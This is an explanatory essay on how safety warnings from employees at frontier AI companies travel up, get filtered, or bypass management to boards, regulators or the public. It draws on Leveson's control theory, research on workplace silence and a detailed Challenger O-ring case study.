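# Employee warnings that bypass management at AI companies

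## How safety information is supposed to travel in an AI company

A bypass warning is a safety concern that an employee takes past the company's management to its board of directors, a regulator, lawmakers or the public. Such warnings at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, drew wide attention in 2024, when current and former staff signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". The underlying problem predates AI. People who do the technical work often see a danger before their superiors do, and they need to tell somebody with the power to act on it. They usually raise concerns through the reporting line, from employee to manager to executive. An employee may bypass management when that route fails, or when the employee no longer trusts it.

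### Accidents as failures of control

*Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in general terms why the route matters. Engineers used to explain an accident as a chain of failures, in which one broken part breaks the next. Leveson argues that this misses many accidents in complex systems, where every part may work as its designers intended. One of her cases is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the method of hazard analysis that grew out of her theory, describes how sensors on the landing legs gave a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, although nothing on it had broken.

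Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a device, needs a goal, which for safety is a limit the process must not cross, and a way to act on the process. It also needs a picture of the process's current state, which Leveson calls a "process model", and feedback to keep that picture accurate. A thermostat has all four: the set temperature, a switch for the heater, the last reading and a sensor. A refinery manager has them too, but the manager's picture has to cover the state of the safety equipment and the training of the crew.

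Accidents tend to happen when the people running a process misunderstand its state, and a common reason is that feedback is missing, late or wrong. It was missing in Lexington, Kentucky, where an aircraft took off from the wrong runway in 2006. Other crews had already got lost on the same temporary taxi routes, and maintenance workers had worried about a crash but did not know whom to tell. Feedback can also be accurate but late. Laboratory samples detect contaminated tap water more accurately than chlorine readings, but people keep drinking the water until the results arrive. Feedback was wrong at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. A control room signal showed that power had reached a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had moved.

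Most hazardous activities have many controllers, one above another, from the machine's operator up to the legislature. Together they form a safety control structure, in which each controller gives instructions to the level below and needs information back. Any route that carries this information is a feedback channel. In diagrams of the structure, arrows for orders point down and arrows for feedback point up. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow shows only that a route exists, not that people follow the order or send the report.

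### The levels of a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that set danger thresholds for their models and the safeguards that go with them. Mylius (2025) observed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the companies did not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying hazards. An outsider therefore has to piece together the control structure from Leveson's generic diagram and the companies' scattered accounts of who decides what.

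The model is at the bottom. Nobody can measure its capabilities directly, so staff learn about them from tests before release, from monitoring how customers use the model and from things going wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of this evidence in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and says the company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The comparison with a refinery is weakest here. Leveson can usually take the limit as given (the tank must not overheat), while AI researchers still disagree about where the limit lies and how to tell that a model is near it, so two honest people can look at the same test and disagree about whether anything is wrong.

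Research and safety teams can retrain the model, add filters, restrict its tools and run more tests. To do this, they need test results, usage logs and some knowledge of what other teams plan to do with the model. At OpenAI, they cannot hold back a release on their own. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* top leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

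Executives set the release date, the budget and the staffing. They need their employees to report test results along with any doubts about them, including how hard the testers tried, what they had no time to test, and who disagreed.

Directors can replace the chief executive, and at some companies they can do more. OpenAI (2025) stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it has used this power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must approve going ahead if the case for doing so rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what already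 exists, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research centre's guide to the company's safety policy. These powers are of little use if directors never hear that staff disagreed, which is a risk because directors don't work at the company day to day.

Regulators and lawmakers can demand tests and reports and impose penalties. The public has looser influence, as voters, customers, journalists and people who sue. Both groups depend heavily on documents the company writes, such as the safety report released with a new model. Leveson's diagram of a regulated American industry lists whistleblowers as one of several feedback channels from company to regulator, alongside certification information and change reports.

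### One concern on its way up

Suppose a tester on a safety team checks a new model two weeks before its release. The company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended network by itself, a threshold that resembles one of OpenAI's. Earlier versions failed every time. The tester gives the new model better tools, and it succeeds in 3 runs out of 20.

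The tester writes this up for the team lead. The lead can order a rerun, and should, because three successes might come from a flaw in the test network. In the rerun, the attack succeeds 4 times out of 20. The lead takes this result to the head of safety, who can ask for more people, more time and a trial of the planned safeguards against the same attack. The head of safety presents it to the advisory group, which recommends holding the release until the safeguards stop the attack, and an executive agrees. The release is delayed by three weeks. The board committee learns why, and somebody tells the tester what happened.

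Leveson counts telling the tester what happened to a report as part of the reporting system. Staff stop using such a system when their reports seem to go into a "black hole", so she wants organizations to acknowledge each report when it arrives and later explain what came of it.

In a variation of this case, the executive reads the numbers and decides that 4 in 20, with tools that few customers have, does not cross the threshold. The release goes ahead, and the board committee hears that the model passed. This decision may be right, because executives see evidence that a tester doesn't, and a threshold crossed by every odd result would soon lose its meaning. But the tester can't tell whether the executive weighed the original result or a milder version of it. Filtering is the loss, delay or softening of a warning as it passes from one level of the company to the next, and small losses at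 each level can add up to a large one.

### The exits past management

The tester can accept the decision or go to the board, the state or the public.

The board is the closest authority above management. Directors can order the executives to stop, and an employee can warn the board without taking company secrets outside the company. But directors get most of their information from the executives whose decision the employee disputes, and may well call those executives first.

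A regulator can enforce the law, and lawmakers can hold hearings and write new rules. Both need some authority over the hazard and staff who can read test reports and tell a serious report from a weak one.

The public cannot order an AI company to do anything, so a public warning works, if at all, by persuading someone with more power over it to act, such as a legislator, a large customer, a director or the employee's own colleagues. Leveson and Thomas list the flaws that a control diagram can expose, and one is feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. A public warning comes close to that. It is also hard to substantiate, because the evidence is often covered by a confidentiality agreement, which forbids a person to reveal the company's non-public information.

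Formal schemes tend to match the reporting route to the severity of the concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on third-party evaluators who test a developer's models from inside the company, proposes that a significant concern go to a designated senior safety employee, a grave or unresolved one to an independent oversight body, and an exceptional one to government. Whistleblower protection is a fallback if the agreed route fails. Such assessments are still voluntary, so a developer that objects to the government step can decline to take part.

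### What counts as a bypass warning

A leak is a release of non-public information without permission. It may have nothing to do with safety, as when someone gives a reporter a product plan. A warning that bypasses management may reveal nothing confidential, but it is also a leak if, for example, an employee gives a journalist an internal test report without permission to show a danger.

A complaint about pay or a manager's conduct is not a bypass warning, because it concerns the employee's own treatment. A safety complaint that stays with the manager is not one either, however forcefully the employee makes it. Company hotlines are harder to classify. Microsoft lets employees raise concerns about its AI safety framework through its existing reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Such a report skips the direct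 manager, but it does not meet the definition unless it reaches the board, because until then it remains with management.

An employee may also resign without giving reasons. Outsiders can then guess that something is wrong, but they can't learn which model or test is involved, and a regulator has nothing to follow up. An employee who resigns and publishes the safety reasons is giving the public a warning that bypasses management.

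Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to an employee because of a warning. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor, existing protections tend to apply only when the warning is on a subject the law covers and the employee follows the established reporting route. The tester in the invented case could be right about the model and still meet neither condition.

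### A backup that fails separately

A route that bypasses management is useful as a backup to the reporting line, provided the two don't fail for the same reasons. Suppose the reporting line loses one serious warning in five, and the bypass route also loses one in five, for unrelated reasons. Both would then lose the same warning about one time in twenty-five. If whatever blocks the reporting line also blocks the bypass route, one warning in five is still lost.

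Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system meant to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, it also shut down the unit that powered the smoke system. A company's routes for reporting safety concerns can have the same flaw. A hotline may lead to someone who works for the executive the report concerns, or the board may know only what the chief executive tells it. An employee who fears dismissal may not use any of the routes. Under compartmentalization, where employees know only about the projects they are cleared for, the colleague who would have recognised the danger may never see the test.

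The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, splits authority. Programme managers may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has found acceptable, and a separate compliance organisation has equal standing with both. Recent changes at OpenAI seem to reduce this kind of separation. The company merged safety and research under one vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

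Merging research and safety teams can be reasonable, since Leveson warns repeatedly against safety groups that sit apart from engineering and have no influence. But she also wants safety decisions kept independent of cost and schedule, and when one person is responsible for both research and safety, a concern that research is moving too fast has to go through that person. An internal audit function, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes, could restore some of that independence if the auditors report to the board.

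The importance of employee warnings also depends on what the law requires a company to disclose. Operators of American nuclear plants must file a report with the regulator whenever an irregular event occurs, so the regulator can learn of a stuck valve even if no engineer speaks up. AI companies have begun to take on reporting duties under Californian and European law, and OpenAI names "employee escalation" as one way it detects incidents, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and the press. But the company itself investigates each incident and decides whether it meets the legal criteria for a report to the authorities. The invented case involves a disputed score on a model that nobody outside the company has used, so there is no incident to report. A regulator would have the company's account of its tests, from the people who decided to release the model. If that account left out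 the 4 runs in 20, the regulator could learn of them only from someone who saw them.

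## How warnings get weakened on the way up

A warning can lose force at five points on its way up the reporting line. An employee has to notice the danger and then decide to mention it. A manager summarizes the warning, a decision-maker reads the summary, and the employee learns from any reply whether to bother next time. Psychologists and economists have studied most of these steps, though mainly in laboratories and ordinary companies. Their research helps explain how an AI company might lose a warning, but it is less useful for estimating how often that happens.

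### Noticing the danger

Employees can report only what they have the time and access to see. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has collected cases in which staff spoke to journalists anonymously. In one case from April 2025, OpenAI insiders said the company had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. Testers previously had six months, and they found some dangerous capabilities only two months in. With a few days, they would probably have missed those capabilities, and their managers would have had no warning to pass on or hold back.

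### Deciding to speak

People dislike passing on bad news even when they had no part in it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for this reluctance, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour towards the messenger or an obvious punishment for delivering the message.

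The effect also appears when the messenger never meets the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, a field experiment published in 1979, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Except in Madrid, more postcards came back when the news was good for the addressee than when it was bad, but only if the message was important. This is discouraging for safety reporting, because important bad news is what a company most needs to hear. A less personal medium doesn't seem to help either. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017), an experiment with 309 people, messengers were just as reluctant to give bad news by text message or email as face to face. They seemed to worry more about distressing the recipient than about how they themselves would look.

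Employees have more reasons to keep quiet when the listener is their boss. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. The most common fear was being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer" or something similar (30%), followed by damage to working relationships (27.5%). A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. Whistleblower law mostly addresses the fear of punishment and can do much less for an engineer whose colleagues stop inviting them to meetings.

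The interviewees were a small group of part-time MBA students at one university who volunteered after hearing what the study was about. They had mostly avoided talking about a colleague's or boss's competence, the way the company worked, and pay, and only a fifth mentioned ethics or fairness. The study is therefore good evidence of why people stay silent, but its 85% figure is not an estimate of how many safety concerns go unspoken.

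The study also suggests that silence spreads among colleagues. Of the 34, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken proposed in 2000 that employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and they called the result organizational silence. This matters for a company that expects problems to be reported because many employees can see them. If ten engineers see the same flaw and all ten have watched a colleague suffer for complaining, the company doesn't have ten independent chances of hearing about it.

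### The manager's summary

Suppose the tester from the earlier example does speak up, and writes that the model completed the attack in 4 runs out of 20 and that there was no time to try stronger tools. The team lead reports 4 successes in 20 with special tools. The head of safety, who has six other results to present, tells the advisory group that the model succeeds occasionally under favourable conditions. The group's note to the executive mentions a small remaining risk. Nobody has lied, and each version is a tolerable summary of the one before it, but the executive never learns that a fifth of the attempts worked or that the testers had no time to try stronger tools.

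The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of drift by having people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each working only from the previous version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl in turn, it was a recognisable cat. People in the chains were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used these experiments to explain why large companies lose control of their own operations. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his article at length. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, called the same problem "whispering down the lane". According to *Inside Leviathan*, by Haeffele and Hobson, he expected the error to grow with the complexity of the message and with the number of people who relay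 it. By that reasoning, a test result that makes sense only with its caveats would be more prone to error than a simpler message.

Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials tend to distort information in the same direction because they want promotion, or at least a quiet life. Honest mistakes could partly cancel out, with some managers making a danger sound worse than it is. But under common conditions, Downs argued, these self-interested distortions accumulate from level to level, and the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He offered these claims as hypotheses about organisations that do not sell their output. He excluded profit-making companies as a whole but included the parts of them whose work has no market price, which would cover a safety team.

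The managers who write the summaries may feel no freer to speak than their staff. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Better evidence on what managers pass on comes from a European consumer goods company that invited all of its roughly 50,000 employees to submit ideas for improving the business. Middle managers judged whether each idea deserved a look from their superiors. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2014), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, analysed 9,765 of these judgments and found that managers in business units with a steeper hierarchy passed on less, even though the ideas weren't bad news and the managers were anonymous to the people who had submitted them. Some economic models predict the opposite,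 because managers with more superiors above them can rely on somebody else to catch their mistakes.

### The reading and the reply

Even careful executives have limited time to read summaries. Williamson argued that as a company grows, its chief executive can learn about the new parts only by giving up detail about the old ones. An executive who once read test reports will then read one paragraph about each test.

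A warning may also reach the wrong person first. In the discussion of *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025), an AIWI campaign post, its organisers describe reports that go to a personnel department that doesn't know how to deal with them, or straight to managers involved in the misconduct. They consider both problems fairly common across industries but do not say how often either occurs at AI companies.

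Staff who hear nothing back tend to stop reporting, as Leveson warned, and a sense of futility may explain why. After their field study, Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran laboratory experiments to find out why people stop passing ideas up. Participants passed on far fewer ideas when they believed their efforts gave them no control over the outcome, while fear of criticism for a mistake played a minor role. Fear probably matters more for a warning that a launch should wait than for a product idea, which threatens nobody. But the result is consistent with Milliken's finding that a quarter of interviewees saw no point in speaking up.

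### What the losses add up to

Williamson expressed the chain as a formula in which *a* is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. In a company with *n* levels, an order crosses *n* − 1 gaps, so if *a* is the same at each gap, *a*^(*n* − 1) of the order reaches the bottom. If the shares differ, the result is their product, so when 90% of an order survives the first gap and 95% of that survives the second, 85.5% gets through.

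The same arithmetic works for reports going up. If *n* is now the number of people or groups who pass the warning on, and each passes on a share *a* of what matters, the share that arrives is *a*^*n*. The tester, the team lead, the head of safety and the advisory group each pass on the tester's result before it reaches the executive. If each passes on 70% of what matters, the executive gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, even though nobody in the chain did a terrible job. The 70%, like the other numbers in this example, is invented to show how the losses combine.

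A single value for *a* is a simplification, because some kinds of content lose much less than others as they pass between levels. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control based on measured output passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people did their work hardly carried over. The study was about managers supervising staff, but if warnings behave similarly, "4 in 20" may reach the executive even if "we ran out of time" does not.

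Williamson also assumed that nobody corrects errors along the way. Other economists objected in 1980 that good monitoring could limit errors, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. This is true if each person hears only from the person directly below. But if an executive reads the tester's own report, that warning has reached them without going through the chain, and the formula doesn't apply to it.

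A bypass warning also avoids the reporting line. Suppose the 24% is the chance that a serious warning gets through that line intact, and a second route, say to a board member, works 20% of the time and fails for unrelated reasons. Both routes then fail in 0.76 × 0.80 of cases, or about 61%, so the warning gets through by at least one route about 39% of the time. The second route adds 15 percentage points even though it is less reliable than the first. Raising each step in the reporting line from 70% to 80% would do about as well, bringing the total to 41%.

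The 39% assumes that every employee is willing to use both routes. Suppose instead that some are too frightened to use either one.

| Employees silenced by fear | Reporting line alone | Reporting line and bypass | Gain from the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 39% | 15 points |
| Half | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Nine in ten | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

If the frightened half would still use the bypass, for example because it was truly anonymous, about 30% of warnings would get through instead of 12%. The bypass would then help more than it did when nobody was afraid. So it matters a great deal whether employees believe in the anonymity they are offered. OpenAI has had a line for anonymous concerns since April 2024. But in another of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages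 and email to work out who could have known the leaked details in news stories. Leaking to a reporter is different from using the company's own line, but a nervous employee may not trust the company to treat them differently.

### What is known about AI staff

There is much less evidence about people who work at AI companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if outside reviewers checked whether a company was following its own safety rules. It argues that some employees would probably withhold or alter what they tell the reviewers. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or peers, or doubt that anything will change. They may also want to protect their pay, and there is experimental evidence that people act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. At an AI company, that reward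 could be a model launch or a rise in the company's value. Confidentiality agreements add a legal worry.

This argument rests mostly on research into auditing in other industries. The same paper cites research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers things they had kept from senior management. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the terms of the review. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what the confidentiality agreements cover.

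*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives an early account of an anonymous survey of AI employees that AIWI ran under its former name, OAISIS. Employees did not know of channels for reporting concerns, or feared retaliation if they used them. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which is close to what Milliken's interviewees described. Another had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. AIWI's campaign post reports similar findings from interviews and repeats the quotation about subtle consequences, so the two documents are not separate evidence. Neither gives the number of participants, and both argue for stronger whistleblower protections.

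A later AIWI survey, developed with Coventry University, has a better design. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops people from speaking up and how their companies assess concerns. Because the survey is anonymous, it includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI plans to remove contradictory responses and has promised a report. Even with a good report, it will be hard to tell how common silence is, because employees with a grievance have more reason to respond and those most afraid may not respond at all. Companies can also make such research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

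AIWI's case collection covers six named people at AI and large technology companies, all of whom raised their concerns internally before going outside. This suggests warnings that bypass management often begin as ordinary internal reports that fail to resolve the concern. But AIWI could only include cases that became public, so the collection would miss concerns that a manager quickly fixed and concerns that nobody raised.

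### Why managers have to filter

Much of this filtering is useful, because most concerns are minor, mistaken or already being dealt with, and the person who raises one often cannot tell. In the consumer goods company, middle managers saw merit in only about half of the ideas they assessed. Those ideas were for new products and processes, but there is no obvious reason why every safety concern should be sound.

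Another invented example shows the drawback of sending everything to the top. Suppose employees raise 1,000 safety concerns in a year, 10 of them serious, and the board's safety committee has time to examine 100 properly. If all 1,000 go straight to the committee and it cannot tell in advance which ones matter, it will examine one serious concern on average. Now suppose managers sort them first, passing on 80% of the serious concerns and 5% of the rest. The committee gets about 58, has time for all of them, and sees 8 of the 10 serious ones. Even if the managers passed on only 24% of the serious ones, as in the chain above, the committee would still see two or three. The committee could hire staff to sort the concerns instead, but the staff would then be doing the filtering.

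This is a strong argument against abolishing filters, and any proposal for a direct line to the board has to answer it, but it is a weaker defence of a particular filter. In the example, managers spare the committee more than 900 examinations but drop two of the ten serious warnings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two warnings were about. They are probably the least convincing of the ten if managers drop concerns that look weak, but they may well be the most important if managers drop concerns that would delay a launch. Managers do sometimes overrule good engineers under pressure to launch, as they did at Thiokol, which made the Challenger shuttle's booster rockets.

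The committee cannot distinguish these situations by reading what the managers send. Downs argued that routes bypassing the middle levels of a hierarchy look inefficient, but the people at the top need them to check how much the official channel is distorting. Tullock favoured random checks of subordinates' work, but in the example, a committee that pulled 40 of the roughly 940 dropped concerns at random would have only about an 8% chance of finding either of the two serious ones. An employee who knows that a manager has buried a serious concern can point the committee directly to it. If 20 employees a year used this route, the committee would have 78 concerns to examine, which is within its limit of 100. The total would soon exceed that limit if employees began sending everything this way, and Downs expected them to, because he thought that demand for any free service rises until it exhausts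 the provider's capacity.

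## The overruled O-ring warnings before the Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 raised their warning through the reporting line, and their company agreed with them for a couple of hours. Then its managers reversed the recommendation, and the NASA officials with the final say never heard about the disagreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes enough testimony for readers to follow the warning from one level to the next, which outsiders can rarely do with a disputed decision at an AI company.

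### The joint and the cold

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the two solid-fuel boosters that supplied most of the shuttle's thrust at launch. Each booster consisted of four steel segments filled with fuel, which workers stacked and joined at the launch site. At each connection, called a field joint, the lip of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster inside the joint to stop hot gas escaping through the gap. Putty shielded them from the heat.

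The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. In 1977, a test with pressurised water showed that the metal parts bent apart under pressure, although the designers had expected them to close up. The gap therefore widened just as the rings needed to seal it, and a ring could seal it only by springing back quickly enough to stay in contact with the metal.

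Rubber stiffens in the cold and springs back more slowly. In early 1985, Thiokol engineers squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the joint had to seal within about 0.6 seconds. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The test left out the gas pressure, which also helps push a ring into place, so it gave a strong reason to worry about cold launches but did not show at what temperature a joint would fail.

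### Eight years of warnings

The first objections came from NASA's own staff. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and one of its engineers, Leon Ray, reported in 1977 that leaving the joint as it was would be "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos making the same point over the next 15 months, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA normally required a backup for such parts, but it waived the rule the following March. Managers at both organisations kept treating the second ring as a working backup.

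By then hot gas had begun to damage the rings in flight, which the designers had never expected. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring and found in a test that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, and this thin margin became the argument for flying. In early 1984, technicians began checking the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty, and from then on more than half of all flights came back with damage in the field joints. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe landing made the next flight seem less risky.

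A flight in January 1985 gave the first clear sign that cold affected the O-rings. They were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and when Boisjoly inspected the boosters he found that gas had got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. He told review meetings at Marshall that he blamed the cold. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalled that NASA's programme managers insisted on softening this for the higher boards. The written record fits his account. An 18-page briefing at Marshall mentioned that low temperature had made a leak more likely, but NASA headquarters received only a single chart with nothing about temperature. Thiokol also held back the results of the plate test, which its engineering managers thought too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

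In June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that gas had burned through the first O-ring and begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger, and managers at the two NASA levels above him did not know it existed.

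Boisjoly wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, on 31 July. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to solve the problem. His supervisor countersigned the memo and stamped it "company private". The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduces the memo.

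The memo led Thiokol to set up a team with five full-time members, but the team struggled to get help or parts. Purchase requests passed through six to eight people, and in October its laboratory was still waiting for an instrument it had needed since mid-September. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began his report that month with the word "HELP!". Boisjoly complained in his own report and never heard back. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, and he told others on the team. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

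In December 1985, Marshall wanted old problems off its tracking list. Thiokol asked it to close the O-ring problem while the team was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, later said he did it "because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director of the booster project, sent the letter to NASA. Seven weeks later, he argued late into the night against the launch. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error.

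### The teleconference

High winds postponed the launch from 27 to 28 January, and forecasters predicted overnight temperatures as low as 18°F (−8°C). Ebeling gathered his colleagues, then telephoned McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch. McDonald asked Thiokol to recommend a minimum launch temperature and wanted the engineers, rather than the programme managers, to decide.

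The first call with Marshall began at 5.45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy head of Marshall's shuttle office, took the call as a recommendation to delay the launch. He suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Texas. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had raised some questions that needed looking into, and he did not tell Aldrich.

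The main call began at 8.45. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, some of them handwritten, and Lund presented the recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest previous launch, not a calculated failure point for the joints, and the engineers were saying that nobody knew what would happen below it.

NASA's managers disputed Thiokol's proposed temperature limit. They argued that cold could not be the whole explanation, because a launch in October 1985 at 75°F had also let soot past a ring. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had let through much more, but when asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Mulloy cited tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature rule for the joint on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and said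 the rule might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch.

At 10.30 Thiokol was still recommending against the launch, and that would probably have been enough to stop it. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Arnie Thompson, another engineer, went up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers,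 including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as any had lost so far and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

Lund later had trouble explaining why he had changed his mind. He testified that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that the booster was not ready, and it couldn't. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved it, since five of Challenger's six field joints held.

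When the line reopened at about 11, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who was still in the room in Utah, later testified that he had had his say and that managers had a right to take an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. The NASA participants had not heard the private discussion, so they could easily have mistaken the silence for agreement.

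Just before the private discussion, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the second ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching. But during the break and afterwards, McDonald argued for a delay, citing the O-rings, ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. He also refused to sign the launch approval, according to KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), an obituary by a reporter who had interviewed him. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster normally signed such documents. Kilminster signed, so McDonald's refusal could not stop the launch.

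### Where the warning stopped

NASA numbered the levels of its launch decision from IV, the contractors, up to I, headquarters. The safety control structure on the morning of the launch looked like this:

| Level | Main people | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers | Boisjoly, Thompson, Ebeling | The evidence on cold, and their own continuing opposition |
| Thiokol managers (IV) | Mason, Lund, Kilminster | The same |
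| Marshall (III) | Mulloy, Reinartz | Thiokol's first recommendation and its reversal, but not the argument in between |
| Johnson (II) | Aldrich | Some earlier O-ring damage, ice on the pad and the recovery ships |
| Headquarters (I) | Jesse Moore | Some earlier O-ring damage |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 p.m. to discuss the ships and the ice, and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the launch broke no temperature rule and that Marshall had settled the matter at its own level. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had resolved it. He was outside the launch chain, so he did not tell Aldrich either. Donald Kutyna, a general on the commission, said that if he had just argued for two hours with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to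 the pilot. One level passed on none of the dispute, so the product in the filtering formula was zero whatever the other levels did.

Other feedback channels had already weakened. In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring Marshall to report most safety problems to Aldrich's level, to streamline the system. Marshall's safety staff worked under the director who oversaw hardware development. The Rogers Commission noted in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program" that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

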